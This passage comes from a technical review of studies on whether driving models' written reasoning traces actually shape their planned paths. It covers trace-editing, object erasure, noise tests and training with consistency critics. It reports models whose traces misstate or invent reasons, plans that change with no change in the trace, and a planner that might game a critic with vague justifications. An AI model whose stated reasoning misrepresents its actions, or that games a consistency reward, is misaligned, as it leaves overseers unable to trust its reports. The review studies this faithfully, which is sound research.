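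The published counts do not include the shape of the road, so how much of the result bends could explain can only be inferred. Suppose that Alpamayo 1.5 always carried out its stated manoeuvre, and that bends decided the final side in half the scenes, equally often in either direction. The plans would still end on the stated side 75% of the time. For that figure to fall to 54%, the top of the interval, bends would have to decide the side in 92% of the scenes. That seems too many for ordinary roads, unless the model tends to nudge away from the direction of the bend, as it did with the trash bin.

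The medians are also evidence that bends are not the full explanation. Bends that go left and right equally often would spread out the endpoints but would not bring the two medians together. If the model regularly moved a metre to the stated side, the medians should be about two metres apart, though a wide spread would make that gap hard to measure with 155 plans.

A car that returns to its lane would explain the medians better. If the car moves left round a parked van and is back in the middle of the lane before the plan ends, the plan's last point is close to where it would have been without the manoeuvre. Whether the plan counts as left or right then depends on a few centimetres. Measuring the plan's largest sideways movement instead of its endpoint would show the move to the left.

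AutoVLA's high rate on the same dataset shows that the endpoint test can detect agreement, but not that the test is free of these problems. On DriveLM, AutoVLA's median endpoints for left and right were 7.06 metres apart, which suggests that many of its stated manoeuvres were turns, too large for a gentle bend to reverse. AutoVLA also received driving instructions prepared as they were for nuScenes, where the command comes from the recorded future path. An instruction to turn left would push both the stated manoeuvre and the plan to the left.

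Mayumu and colleagues found that Alpamayo-R1's nudges matched its traces 100% of the time, whereas Manalu and colleagues found a 49% match for stated directions in general. But Mayumu and colleagues define rules only for stopping, slowing and turning, so the perfect score could just as easily come from a lenient rule for nudges as from a perfect model.

Other developers use different references. *XCoT-VLA* (2026) identifies manoeuvres in recorded drives partly by displacement relative to the lane. Jiang and colleagues use the average bend of the path in the camera image. The table gives the likely result for a car that keeps to its lane round a long right-hand bend.

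| Work | Reference for sideways movement | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues, lane-aware monitor | Centre of the lane | Keeping lane |
| *XCoT-VLA* | Lane, with other motion data | Keeping lane |
| Wagner and colleagues | Initial heading | Steering right |
| Manalu and colleagues | Sideways position of the last point | Ends on the right |
| Jiang and colleagues | Average bend of the path in the image | Steering right, if the bend is sharp enough |

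Rescoring Manalu and colleagues' 155 plans by their largest movement from the lane centre would show how many of the 84 apparent contradictions are real. Until someone does that, the count is good evidence that Alpamayo 1.5's stated direction does not predict where its plan ends, but much weaker evidence that the car moves the wrong way within its lane.

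## Does the plan depend on what the system saw and said?

A model can work out its plan and its reasoning trace separately from the same images, so agreement between the two cannot show that the plan depends on the trace. To test what the plan depends on, an engineer has to change something, for example by replacing the words in the trace or erasing an object from the images, and then run the model again.

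Suppose two models are each driving a car toward the pedestrian on the crossing. Model A writes a trace and plans from it, while Model B plans from the images and writes its trace separately. Both write "Stop for the pedestrian on the crossing" and both stop, so they get the same score for agreement between trace and action. An engineer then replaces each trace with "Crossing clear, keep speed" and leaves the images unchanged. Model A drives on, while Model B still stops. The test shows that only A uses its trace to plan, and that a false trace can make A drive into the crossing while the pedestrian is on it.

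### Editing the words

Manalu and colleagues ran this kind of test on Alpamayo 1.5, Alpamayo-R1, AutoVLA and ORION, which answers questions about the scene before it plans. They let each model write its trace, edited the text, and made the model plan again with the same images, motion history and instructions.

| Edit | What happens to the trace |
|---|---|
| Delete | Nothing replaces it |
| Filler | Meaningless symbols of the same length replace it |
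| Swap | A decision from another scene replaces the original |
| Mistake | A language model rewrites the decision, for instance from "nudge left" to "nudge right" |
| Negate | A fixed template reverses the decision, for instance from stopping for a pedestrian to keeping speed |
| Paraphrase | A language model rewords it without changing the meaning |

A model may react to any new wording, even when the meaning is the same. Manalu and colleagues therefore subtract the effect of the paraphrase in each scene:

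effect of edit = D(plan after edit, original plan) − D(plan after paraphrase, original plan)

D is the average displacement between two plans from the same model, so it measures how far the plan moves, not how good it is. If negating the decision moves a plan by 0.9 metres and paraphrasing it moves the plan by 0.3, the effect is 0.6 metres. Manalu and colleagues compare this effect with how far the plan moves when they blank the cameras, which is 3.28 metres for Alpamayo 1.5. The table gives each average effect as a share of the movement from blanking the cameras, calculated from the published figures.

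| Model and dataset | Delete | Filler | Swap | Mistake | Negate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19% | 17% | 1% | 8% | 1% |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 26% | 17% | 4% | 10% | 1% |
| ORION, DriveLM | 7% | 8% | 1% | −1% | 4% |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 7% | 1% | 2% | 15% | 3% |
| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0% | 3% | 14% | 19% | 18% |

AutoVLA's and ORION's plans changed more when the text was missing or meaningless than when it stated a different decision. Alpamayo 1.5's plan, by contrast, changed considerably when its trace was false, but deleting the trace changed the plan no more than rewording it did. The images probably already contain most of what a true trace would add, so the model loses little without one, but a false trace shifts the plan away from what the images support.

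The wording of the false sentence also affects the result. The "mistake" and "negate" edits both reverse the decision, but for Alpamayo-R1 one had an effect of 15% and the other, which uses a template, had an effect of 3%. A tester who had tried only the template edit would have concluded that this model's plan barely depends on its trace.

Manalu and colleagues describe the link between words and plan as weak, even for Alpamayo 1.5. But blanking the cameras is a severe comparison, because it removes the road, the lanes and every vehicle at once, and changing one sentence should not move a plan that far. The "mistake" edit moved the last point of Alpamayo 1.5's plan 2.09 metres more than the paraphrase did, about the gap between the stopped car and the crossing in the pedestrian example. It would be fairer to compare the plan's movement with how far it has to move to carry out the new sentence.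 D also doesn't measure direction, so a plan that moves 0.6 metres the wrong way counts as much as one that moves 0.6 metres the way the edit requires.

### Erasing an object

Manalu and colleagues also changed the scene. They identified the object given as the reason in a trace, located it in every camera frame, and used an image-editing model to erase it along with its shadows and reflections. After discarding poor edits, they had 157 cases for Alpamayo 1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA. Each model then generated a new trace and plan from the edited images.

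None of the new traces cited the erased object as present, which is good evidence that these mentions depend on the images. The plans did not always follow the new traces. In one case, Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it would nudge to the right around a stopped truck. With the truck erased, it wrote that it would nudge to the left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but its planned path stayed about the same. Manalu and colleagues do not report how often this happened.

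If erasing an object changes the plan, the test cannot show whether the change came directly from the edited images or indirectly through the new trace, because the system uses those images to produce both the trace and the plan. The test also covers only objects that the trace named, so it would miss a cyclist who influenced the plan but was not mentioned in the trace.

Many visible objects should have no effect on the plan, so a plan that stays the same after an object is removed is not always wrong. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) sorts objects by their effect on the car's movement. An object is active if removing it would change how the car moves, and dormant if it has no effect now but could within half a second, like a pedestrian waiting beside a crossing. Any other object, such as a car parked well out of the way, is a distractor, and removing it should not change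 the plan.

Chembu and colleagues also use words to describe changes to a scene, such as a green light turning red, and compare the resulting plans with 1,000 reference paths. Models that answered causal questions well did not produce more accurate paths. Their plans tended to change either too much or not at all. A language-model pipeline with collision checks generated the reference paths, so they are plausible responses to each change, not records of what a driver did.

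### Encoded, influential and achievable responses

Suppose a car plans to drive into an obstacle. Cercola and colleagues separate three possible causes, each with its own test:

- Is the hazard encoded? A tester checks whether a simple program can detect the obstacle from the model's internal representation of the images.
- Is it influential? A tester adds the obstacle while keeping everything else the same, and measures how much the plan changes.
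- Is a safe response achievable? A tester supplies the obstacle's position directly while the model generates its path, and checks whether the result is a safe plan.

The first two tests used pairs of scenes built in the CARLA simulator that were identical except that one contained a stationary obstacle 8 to 30 metres ahead. A linear decoder, which adds up weighted values from Alpamayo 1.5's image representation, separated the scenes with an AUC of 0.998. The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that the decoder gives a higher score to a randomly chosen scene with an obstacle than to one without, so guessing would give 0.5.

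The system therefore encoded the obstacle, yet in these same scenes 58.1% of the sampled plans entered its footprint. At six new sites, the share was 65.0%. Most plans that started 8 metres away braked almost to a stop, but too late.

For the closed-loop test, Cercola and colleagues placed a stationary vehicle 40 metres ahead of the car in 24 scenes reconstructed in AlpaSim. The car had a frontal collision in about four in five runs, compared with about one in four without the stationary vehicle. At the replanning moments they examined, the vehicle was 8 to 24 metres ahead, and the car could still have stopped by braking gently, at 1.4 metres per second squared or less.

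A vehicle inserted into a reconstructed scene may look odd, so a stricter test used a lead vehicle that was already there. In one run the lead vehicle drove on as recorded, and in the other it stopped at a place it had occupied in the recording. In 24 scenes, the car behind had to brake to avoid the stopped vehicle. The car slowed by about 2 metres per second compared with the first run, but still touched the stopped vehicle in 13 of the 24 scenes. It never touched the lead vehicle in the runs where that vehicle drove on.

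### What moved the plan instead

Cercola and colleagues removed or changed one input at a time in 120 recorded clips. Removing the car's motion history changed the planned forward movement roughly ten times as much as blanking the cameras. Swapping the reasoning trace changed it least. Planned sideways movement depended much more on the images.

Some of this dominance is unavoidable. Any planner needs the car's current speed, because the difference between 5 and 15 metres per second changes the car's position six seconds later by up to 60 metres. A strong response to speed is a fault only if it prevents a sufficient response to the obstacle, and the paired scenes are better evidence of whether it does.

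In another 273 moments from real drives, the planned distance had a correlation of 0.645 with speed and 0.009 with the distance to a stationary object ahead. The second correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of those objects were cars parked at the kerb and none required braking. A good planner would not have shortened its path for them either.

To test the effect of the reasoning, Cercola and colleagues also turned a stopped vehicle sideways across the lane, 8 metres ahead. The share of reasoning traces that proposed a stop rose from 10.4% to 99.0%, but the planned distance changed by only 0.41 metres. Turning the vehicle also changes the images, so they treat this result as supporting evidence. The planned distance may also have had little room to change, since most plans already braked nearly to a stop with the vehicle that close.

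### Steering with obstacle geometry

To test whether a safe response was achievable, Cercola and colleagues changed how Alpamayo 1.5 generates a path but not its weights. The action expert starts with random numbers and turns them into a trajectory in a series of small steps. They added a correction to each step:

next path = current path + ordinary step − strength × gradient of the penalty

The penalty grows as the path runs further past a safe stopping point, and the gradient gives the direction in which it rises fastest. Subtracting the gradient therefore pulls the path back. The stopping point comes from the obstacle's exact position and length:

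safe distance = distance to obstacle's centre − half its length − allowance for the front of the car − safety margin

with a minimum of 1 metre. This correction cut the share of plans entering the obstacle from 58.1% to 14.5%, and from 65.0% to 6.0% at the new sites. The remaining 14.5% all came from scenes with the obstacle 8 metres ahead, where a car or truck left no room to stop. So roughly a quarter of the original 58.1% was probably beyond the help of any braking. In the 24 closed-loop scenes that required braking, contacts fell from 13 to none.

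The result shows that the path generator can produce a stop. It does not show that a clearer image or a better reasoning trace would have led to one, because the correction towards stopping came from outside the model. The corrected car was also very cautious, with a median gap of 18 metres to the stopped vehicle.

Cercola and colleagues next replaced the exact geometry with estimates decoded from the model's own image representation. At the new CARLA sites, the best version cut the share of plans entering the obstacle to 11.7%. The decoders did not transfer to AlpaSim's images. Even after refitting, they were better at distinguishing a vehicle from an empty road than a stopped vehicle from a moving one.

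This weakens the diagnosis for the stopped-car test. The AUC of 0.998 shows that the model encoded the presence of an obstacle in CARLA. In the 13 contacts in AlpaSim, the model also had to register that the vehicle ahead had stopped, and the refitted decoders performed poorly at telling stopped vehicles from moving ones. Some of those contacts may therefore have begun with a failure of perception.

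Cercola and colleagues acknowledge two wider limits. All the hazards were synthetic, because human drivers rarely get into situations where they must brake for a stationary obstacle in their path. Also, the model doesn't necessarily use the information that a decoder can extract from it. For example, a network can represent a pedestrian in a form that its path generator never uses.

### Replacing the trace while the car drives

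Nguyen and colleagues replaced traces in CARLA and reached a more favourable verdict on Alpamayo 1.5. As a control, they first reinserted each model's own trace, which did not change Alpamayo's plans when the random numbers were the same. They then inserted false sentences on an empty city road. The middle column gives the change in a single plan, and the last column gives the change in distance driven when they inserted the sentence at every step.

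| Text inserted in Alpamayo 1.5 | Planned distance over 2 s | Distance driven after 5.9 s (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Its own trace | 0.00 m | −0.6 m (−1.2 to 0.0) |
| Accelerate, the road is clear | +0.08 m | +0.2 m (−0.6 to 1.1) |
| Stop for a pedestrian | −0.35 m | −14.9 m (−21.9 to −7.9) |
| Stop for a stationary car | −0.39 m | −20.1 m (−23.0 to −17.1) |

The plans changed in the direction the words described. Manalu and colleagues measured only distances, which cannot show the direction of a change. But in the released version of Alpamayo-R1, the two braking sentences shortened plans by only 4 to 7 centimetres.

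ORION had the highest agreement between trace and action of the three models, from 74% to 100% depending on the scene and distance. Nguyen and colleagues took a trace that had made ORION slow down and inserted it throughout other runs on the same road. They then tried the same trace with its words shuffled, and the word "depicts" repeated many times, because that word appeared in all of ORION's traces on that road.

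| Text inserted in ORION | Planned distance over 3 s | Average speed when driving |
|---|---|---|
| Its own trace | 0.00 m | 6.45 m/s |
| The trace that had caused braking | −0.43 m | 5.43 m/s |
| The same words, shuffled | −0.42 m | 5.41 m/s |
| "depicts", 150 times in each answer | −3.72 m | 3.53 m/s |
| Slow down and stop for a pedestrian | +0.19 m | 8.17 m/s |
| Slow down and stop for a red light | +0.22 m | 8.18 m/s |

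Text about a pedestrian made ORION drive faster, and nonsense text made it brake. The trace that had originally caused braking even included a proposal to keep speed. ORION's plan depends on its text, but not on the text's meaning. The high agreement between the text and the plan probably arises because both depend on the same images.

A plan that depends on the meaning of the reasoning text can be misled when that text is false. Nguyen and colleagues put real obstacles in front of Alpamayo 1.5 and at every step inserted a sentence stating that the road was clear. The car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in 4 of 4 runs and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in 3 of 4. When a stopped car filled the lane, the sentence had no effect. Without the false text, the model stopped every time. They conclude that words can override the images when an obstacle is visually small, though four runs per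 condition are too few to determine how small.

Invented reasons also affected the driving. On a suburban road, Alpamayo 1.5 got stuck in all four runs while its reasoning traces described speed bumps and animals that were not there. When Nguyen and colleagues replaced those traces with the instruction to accelerate, the system completed the route in every run.

The researchers regard the size of Alpamayo's effects as an upper limit, because CARLA's images are unfamiliar to the model and may make it rely more on the words. This caution does not apply to ORION, which was trained on CARLA.

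### Training without reasoning or images

In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) changed the training rather than the trace. They built about 50,000 examples from nuPlan, a dataset of real drives, and trained versions of the same 7-billion-parameter model with different information left out. The scores below are nuPlan's own scores out of 100 and cover the first three seconds of driving. In the closed-loop test, other road users did not react.

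| Version | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, reasoning, motion and route | 92.56 | 92.38 | 2.15% |
| No reasoning | 92.58 | 92.60 | 2.55% |
| No reasoning, no images | 92.92 | 92.54 | 2.45% |
| Reasoning and images, no past positions | 82.82 | 87.93 | 5.09% |
| Reasoning and images, no motion or route | 54.56 | 79.19 | 6.58% |

A version of the system with neither images nor reasoning drove as well as the full version, while removing information about the car's motion and route caused a large drop in driving performance. Song and colleagues therefore propose that the reasoning is a by-product of training rather than a cause of the plan. They call this the reasoning-planning decoupling hypothesis.

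The table shows that a model can pass this test without looking at the road, much as earlier studies found for nuScenes. It is weaker evidence about whether the full model uses its trace, because each row is a separately trained model. One model may learn to rely on its reasoning while another learns to reach the same score without it. Manalu and colleagues raise this objection, which is why they edit the trace of a single fixed model.

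Song and colleagues offer attention weights as further evidence. In the last layer, 27% of the planned path's attention went to motion and route text, 19% to the reasoning and 2% to the images. A 19% share does not obviously mean that the reasoning was neglected, and attention weights, high or low, do not establish what caused the output.

Their interventions are more persuasive. When they mirrored the sideways part of the car's past movement, so that a car that had come from the left appeared to have come from the right, the model reversed its planned direction. In some cases it still wrote correct reasons for a left turn while planning a right turn, so the movement history determined the direction rather than the written reasons. Song and colleagues do not report how often this happened.

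### When noise changes both outputs

Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), in *Lost in Fog*, report a strong link between traces and plans in Alpamayo-R1. They added eight kinds of artificial noise, fog or lighting change to the camera images of 1,996 recorded drives, and compared each output with the one from clean images. A trace counted as changed if even one word differed. The plan moved by an average of 21.8 metres when the trace changed and 4.1 metres when it stayed the same, a ratio of 5.3.

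These are not average distances between the paths. The published formula is the length of the whole difference between two trajectories:

deviation = √(d₁² + d₂² + … + d₆₄²)

If every one of the 64 points is 1 metre out of place, the deviation is 8 metres. A deviation of 21.8 metres therefore corresponds to a typical gap of about 2.7 metres per point, and 4.1 metres to about half a metre. Priyadershi and Frtunikj treat any deviation above 5 metres as unsafe and large enough to cross several lanes, but by this formula a 5-metre deviation corresponds to a typical gap of about 0.6 metres.

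The ratio does not show that the changed words caused the plan to change. For example, noise could corrupt the model's picture of the scene in 300 of 1,000 drives, and that picture could then affect the trace and the plan separately.

| Picture after the noise | Drives | Traces that change | Movement of the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 700 | 35 | 3 m |
| Corrupted | 300 | 270 | 24 m |

Among the 305 drives with a changed trace, the plan moves by an average of (35 × 3 + 270 × 24) / 305 = 21.6 metres. Among the other 695, it moves by an average of (665 × 3 + 30 × 24) / 695 = 3.9 metres. The first average is 5.5 times the second, slightly more than the published ratio, even though neither output affects the other in this example. Priyadershi and Frtunikj describe the link as correlational and suggest that the two outputs may share an internal representation.

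Among drives with the same kind of noise, the ratio was 13.5 in light fog and 2.7 under the heaviest noise, so the strength of the noise is not the full explanation. But this comparison does not remove the problem, because the same fog can hide a distant car in one scene and nothing important in another, which would again change both outputs together.

Random sampling may add to the ratio. Priyadershi and Frtunikj reset the random seed before each run, and the model uses random numbers to choose words and to start the path. If the new trace has a different length, the path may start from different random numbers and move for that reason alone. Running clean images with several seeds would show how large this effect is.

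They also intervened by limiting the trace to a single token, which raised average displacement error on clean images from 2.01 to 2.31 metres. This made the plans slightly worse, but it also put the model in a situation it had not been trained for. Priyadershi and Frtunikj note that a stricter control would replace the trace with dummy text of the same length.

A changed trace can still be a useful warning that the plan has changed, even if it did not cause the change. Across all eight conditions, the trace changed for 65% of the plans that moved by more than 5 metres and 10% of the rest. To use this warning on the road, an engineer would need a substitute for the clean image, because a car driving through fog does not have one.

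### Four response patterns

Mayumu and colleagues disturbed Alpamayo-R1's input in a similar way, blurring the front camera's images and covering a tenth of the image area. They then sorted the model's responses by which output changed. The third column gives their labels.

| Trace | Plan | Label | Count (of 265) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed | Changed | Faithful | 221 | 83.4% |
| Same | Changed | Silent failure | 38 | 14.3% |
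| Changed | Same | Reason-only shift | 5 | 1.9% |
| Same | Same | Robust | 1 | 0.4% |

They consider the 14.3% most dangerous, because someone monitoring only the text would get no sign that the plan had changed. That concern is justified for large changes. But a car that stops half a metre earlier for the same pedestrian needs no new explanation, so some of the 38 may be harmless.

The label "faithful" is too strong. Of the 265 cases, the trace changed in 226 and the plan changed in 259. If these changes were independent, both would be expected in 226 × 259 / 265, or 220.9, cases, and both occurred in 221. The published counts therefore give no sign that a plan is more likely to change when the trace does. With only six unchanged plans, they could not have shown much of a link anyway.

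The experiment also lacks a measure of ordinary variation. When Mayumu and colleagues ran the same clean clip with three different random seeds, the traces were not all identical in 88 of 100 clips. In each of those clips, at least two of the three pairs of runs must differ, so two runs of the same clip produced different traces at least 59% of the time. Unless the disturbed and undisturbed runs shared a seed, much of the 83.4% could have occurred without any blur. The text-editing study addresses a similar problem with its paraphrase control, which subtracts the response to a harmless change.

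### A condition that an unused trace also meets

Mayumu and colleagues propose a mathematical condition for a perfectly faithful model:

I(R; T | X) ≈ 0

R is the trace, T the trajectory and X the input. I, the conditional mutual information, measures how much the trace reduces uncertainty about the trajectory once the input is known. They interpret a value near zero as a sign that the reasoning comes from the scene and does not merely justify the plan afterwards.

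The value is exactly zero when

P(plan | trace, observation) = P(plan | observation)

This condition holds when the plan's probabilities are the same whatever the trace contains, so a model that ignores its trace meets it perfectly. Suppose an obstacle stands in the middle of a wide lane and the car can pass safely on either side.

| Model | Trace | Plan | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores its trace | "Pass left" or "pass right", at random | Always passes on the left | 0 |
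| Follows its trace | "Pass left" or "pass right", at random | Passes on the stated side | 1 bit |
| Has only one response | Always "pass left" | Always passes on the left | 0, whether or not it uses the trace |

The condition accepts the model whose words don't affect its plan and rejects the one that does what it writes. Requiring a high value instead would not solve the problem, because a model that picked a side at random, planned the path and then described it would also give 1 bit. A tester has to change the words to distinguish that model from one that follows them.

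### Which disagreements remain

Much of the apparent conflict between the studies of Alpamayo 1.5 comes from how they measure the trace's effect. Cercola and colleagues found that the trace affected forward movement less than any other input did, while Nguyen and colleagues call its effect strong. Nguyen and colleagues use Cohen's d, the average change divided by how much the changes vary, which was about −1 for the braking sentences. A small but consistent change can give a large value. Here the two-second plan became 0.39 metres shorter, a small change compared with the effect of removing the speed history.

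Small changes also add up as the car drives. With the stationary-car sentence inserted at every step, the car was 2.1 metres behind after two seconds and 20.1 metres behind after 5.9 seconds. Each new plan starts from a slower car, and the model probably carries the slowing forward because it depends on its speed history. The effect also depends on the replacement text. A trace swapped in from another drive may propose much the same speed, whereas Nguyen and colleagues wrote sentences that called for a stop.

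Song and colleagues found no benefit from reasoning, while Priyadershi and Frtunikj found a small one. The two studies tested different things. A model trained without traces can learn to plan without them, but a model trained with them may plan worse when they are removed. Similarly, Mayumu and colleagues recorded only whether each plan moved. Nearly all the plans did, so the study could not detect the relationship that *Lost in Fog* found in how far plans moved.

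Results on whether Alpamayo 1.5 stops for a stationary car are harder to reconcile. It stopped in all of Nguyen and colleagues' undisturbed runs in CARLA, but hit the stationary car in most of Cercola and colleagues' runs in AlpaSim. The simulators, speeds and starting distances differed. Nguyen and colleagues limited the approaching car to about 8.5 metres per second and started it 60 metres from the obstacle. Running the same approach at several speeds in both simulators would show which difference matters.

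These experiments also do not show whether a correct trace could prevent a crash. Nguyen and colleagues inserted braking sentences on empty roads and false reassurance in front of obstacles, but neither they nor Cercola and colleagues inserted "Stop for the stationary vehicle" in the 24 scenes where the car had to brake. If adding that sentence brought contacts well below 13, the words would have enough influence to help, and the fault would lie partly in what the model wrote. If contacts stayed near 13, better reasoning would not be enough to stop the car.

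## What happens when agreement is rewarded in training or enforced while driving?

Rewarding agreement in training makes a system's reasoning trace and plan match more often, and enforcing it while driving can make them match almost every time. This makes the driving safer only if the trace is right, because following a mistaken trace more closely makes the plan worse. Safety therefore depends largely on whether the training or the enforcement also checks the trace against the scene.

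### Alpamayo before and after reinforcement learning

Foutter and colleagues first tested whether a model's reasoning improves when reinforcement learning improves its trajectories. They ran the same 200 samples, without route instructions, through versions of an Alpamayo model from before and after this training. An annotator compared each pair of reasoning traces with the camera image and judged whether the traces differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene. The researchers separately recorded which version's path was closer to the human driver's, both sideways and lengthwise.

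The later version's sideways error fell most reliably where the annotator preferred its trace, but it also fell where both traces were equally ungrounded and where the annotator preferred the earlier version's trace. Where the traces were similar, lengthwise error fell about as much whether or not they were grounded. The earlier version did better only where one ungrounded explanation had replaced another.

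Foutter and colleagues call the link between reasoning and trajectory inconclusive. Sorting 200 samples into six categories leaves an average of 33 in each, so the win rate within any one category is imprecise. It is also not necessarily a fault if the path improves while the reasoning trace stays the same. "Stop for the pedestrian" is correct whether the car stops smoothly before the crossing or brakes late, and training may have improved only the braking. The cases where the path improved but the trace got worse are more clearly a problem. They show that lower trajectory error does not guarantee better explanations.

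### A critic for each link

Foutter and colleagues then trained a critic, Pinocchio, to score each of their five links between the images, the trace and the path. It is a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters. Its 40,000 training examples came in equal parts from four sources:

- traces that Gemini had written for recorded drives
- the planner's own outputs after imitation learning
- records in which a program had swapped one part, such as the scene description, for the same part of another record
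- records in which Gemini had deliberately introduced one subtle contradiction

Gemini labelled every link in these examples as consistent or inconsistent. On 250 held-out annotations, Pinocchio's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on consistent links and its accuracy on inconsistent links) was 0.94 for the link from justification to meta-action. It was lower for the two links that require checking the images, at 0.81 for images to scene description and 0.78 for description to justification.

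During reinforcement learning, the planner's reward was

reward = −ADE + sum over the five links of ln P(link is consistent) + format score

P is Pinocchio's estimated probability, and the format score is 1 for a well-formed answer and −10 otherwise. If every link has a probability of 0.95, the links contribute −0.26 to the reward. If one falls to 0.05, they contribute −3.20. That drop lowers the reward as much as moving the whole path about 2.9 metres further from the human driver's.

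The table compares this reward with three others on about 20,000 German scenes. All the planners started from the same imitation-trained model, and Gemini judged the links.

| Reward | ADE (m) | All five links pass | Images to description | Meta-action to path | Justification to path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 6.117 | 27.7% | 48.0% | 60.1% | 43.2% |
| Closeness to the human path | 4.169 | 43.4% | 51.7% | 73.6% | 59.1% |
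| Match with expert reasoning | 4.282 | 57.5% | 76.9% | 78.3% | 64.8% |
| Trace raises confidence in the model's own plan | 5.546 | 25.0% | 45.7% | 51.6% | 38.0% |
| Pinocchio and closeness to the human path | 4.324 | 61.4% | 69.2% | 82.5% | 71.1% |

Pinocchio's planner had the highest share of outputs passing all five links, but its average displacement error (ADE) was about 16 centimetres higher than that of the planner trained on the human path alone. The planners' pass rates ranked in the same order on American scenes, at 64.8% for Pinocchio's planner, 62.4% for the one trained to match expert reasoning and 47.4% for the one trained on the human path alone.

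### Rewarding every link or only the last

Rewarding closeness to the human path raised the share of grounded scene descriptions by only 3.7 percentage points. Pinocchio, which compares the description with the image, raised it by 21.2 points, and the expert-reasoning judge by 28.9. That judge, another vision-language model, received the camera image together with a reference description, justification, decision and path, and scored the planner's whole answer from 0 to 5. Pinocchio did better than the judge on the links to the path, which it scores separately. Foutter and colleagues attribute Pinocchio's weaker grounding to the critic's lower accuracy on the links that involve the image.

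The reward based on the model's own plan did worst. Its published formula is

reward = tanh(10 × [ln P(plan | trace, images) − ln P(plan | images)])

The reward is high when adding the trace makes the model more confident in the trajectory it just produced. The trace "Crossing clear, keep speed" can earn the full reward if it makes the model more confident in driving over the crossing. Under this reward, grounding fell slightly, and so did the share of paths that carried out the stated meta-action. A trace can raise the model's confidence in a path without describing that path correctly. NVIDIA's agreement reward for Alpamayo-R1 avoids this problem by comparing the manoeuvre stated in the trace with the one in the trajectory.

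If training rewards only the last link, a planner that doesn't mention the pedestrian and drives on would score as highly as one that stops. Pinocchio should lower the reward for the first link. But if it has learned from Gemini's labels to overlook omissions, every link would score as highly as it would for a correct stop.

The correction then has to come from the human path, which works only if the recorded driver stopped. A car that holds 8 metres per second has travelled 16, 32 and 48 metres after two, four and six seconds, while the human driver had travelled 13, 19 and 20. The average error over those three points is 14.7 metres, which brings a far larger penalty than one bad link would.

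### How far to trust Pinocchio's results

Gemini wrote the traces from which the planner first learned, labelled the critic's examples and judged the final results. Pinocchio's higher score therefore partly measures how well the planner learned to produce outputs that Gemini rates highly. This matters most for its 3.9-point lead over the expert-reasoning judge, which was not trained on Gemini's verdicts, although its reference traces came from Gemini. To check Gemini's judgments, four people labelled traces from the critic's dataset, but not outputs of the planners trained with these rewards.

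Gemini's instructions also meant that the planner could easily raise its score by writing vague justifications, because one that made no specific claim about movement counted as consistent with the path. "Proceed with care near the crossing" would pass with almost any path, while "Brake to a stop before the crossing" would fail if the car didn't stop. Comparing how specific the traces were before and after training would show whether the planner had learned to write vaguer ones.

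Foutter and colleagues did test the planners on new hazards. They took 66 German scenes and had Gemini paint a fire, an oncoming vehicle in the wrong lane, a fallen cyclist or a similar danger into the front camera image. Gemini then compared each model's output on the original and edited scenes. It judged whether the reasoning identified the hazard and proposed a suitable response, whether the path changed in a sensible direction, and whether the two fitted each other and the hazard. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

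| Model | Reasoning responded | Plan responded | Both responded consistently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with Pinocchio | 12 of 66 | 21 of 66 | 5 of 66 (7.6%) |
| Trained to match expert reasoning | 6 of 66 | 14 of 66 | 3 of 66 (4.5%) |
| Trained on the human path | 11 of 66 | 16 of 66 | 3 of 66 (4.5%) |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 11 of 65 | 10 of 65 | 3 of 65 (4.6%) |

Foutter and colleagues describe Pinocchio's result as 1.6 times Alpamayo's, but that is five scenes against three, a difference chance could easily produce. Pinocchio's lead on plans alone, 21 scenes against 10, is more substantial. But in at least 9 of those 21 scenes, the better plan came with reasoning that did not respond properly to the hazard.

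The standard for the plans was also lenient. The judge was instructed to look for a logical reaction, not a perfect manoeuvre, so a car that slowed but still hit the cyclist could have counted as a success. None of the models had trained on AI-generated images, and Foutter and colleagues treat the results as an indication of the general trend, not a measure of driving competence.

### Rules that check a written answer

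A program can replace the critic if the reasoning comes in a fixed form. *Cognitive Dual-Process Planning for Autonomous Driving with Structured Scene Knowledge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a 4-billion-parameter model to fill in fields for road conditions, important objects, free lanes and intended action, then choose one steering label and one speed label. The model does not produce a trajectory. A separate module sends simple scenes to a faster mode with no written reasoning.

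Their validator applies nine rules to the completed fields. These are the main ones:

| Content of the model's own answer | Choice that breaks the rule |
|---|---|
| Obstacle or pedestrian in the car's path | Anything except slowing or stopping |
| Red light or stop sign for the car's lane | Anything except stopping |
| Target lane blocked | Changing into that lane |
| Uncertain object, lane or visibility | Accelerating |
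| No signal, no important object, lane free | Slowing or stopping without explanation |
| Stated intention to steer or change speed | A label that conflicts with it |

These rules check the planned action against the model's description of the scene. If the description includes the pedestrian, keeping speed breaks a rule. If it omits the pedestrian and says the lane is free, the validator accepts keeping speed, which is dangerous, and rejects an unexplained stop, which would be safer.

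Yang and colleagues scored perception separately, using F1 to compare the items in each answer with a reference list. They also rewarded accurate perception in training. Their test set had 574 scenes, which they verified by hand, but the share passing the rules covers only the complex scenes.

| Training | Passes the rules | Both labels correct | Perception F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None for this task | 72.20% | 17.77% | 43.52% |
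| Imitation | 62.15% | 70.73% | 78.62% |
| Reinforcement learning without imitation first | 85.75% | 42.51% | 62.31% |
| Imitation, then rewards for format and correct labels | 71.50% | 75.61% | 77.68% |
| The same, with rewards for perception and consistency | 96.96% | 79.27% | 90.34% |
| The same, with a reward for caution | 97.20% | 80.14% | 88.46% |

The full method improved all three measures over imitation alone. But consistency alone was a poor guide to accuracy. The model not trained for the task satisfied the rules more often than the imitation-trained one, although it chose the right pair of labels only a quarter as often.

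Reinforcement learning without imitation is the clearest case. If its figures come from the same test set, 330 of the 574 pairs of labels were wrong. Only 146 scenes were simple, so at least 184 of the errors were in the 428 complex scenes. Only 61 answers in the complex scenes broke a rule, so at least 123 of the 367 answers that passed every rule, about a third, still led to the wrong choice.

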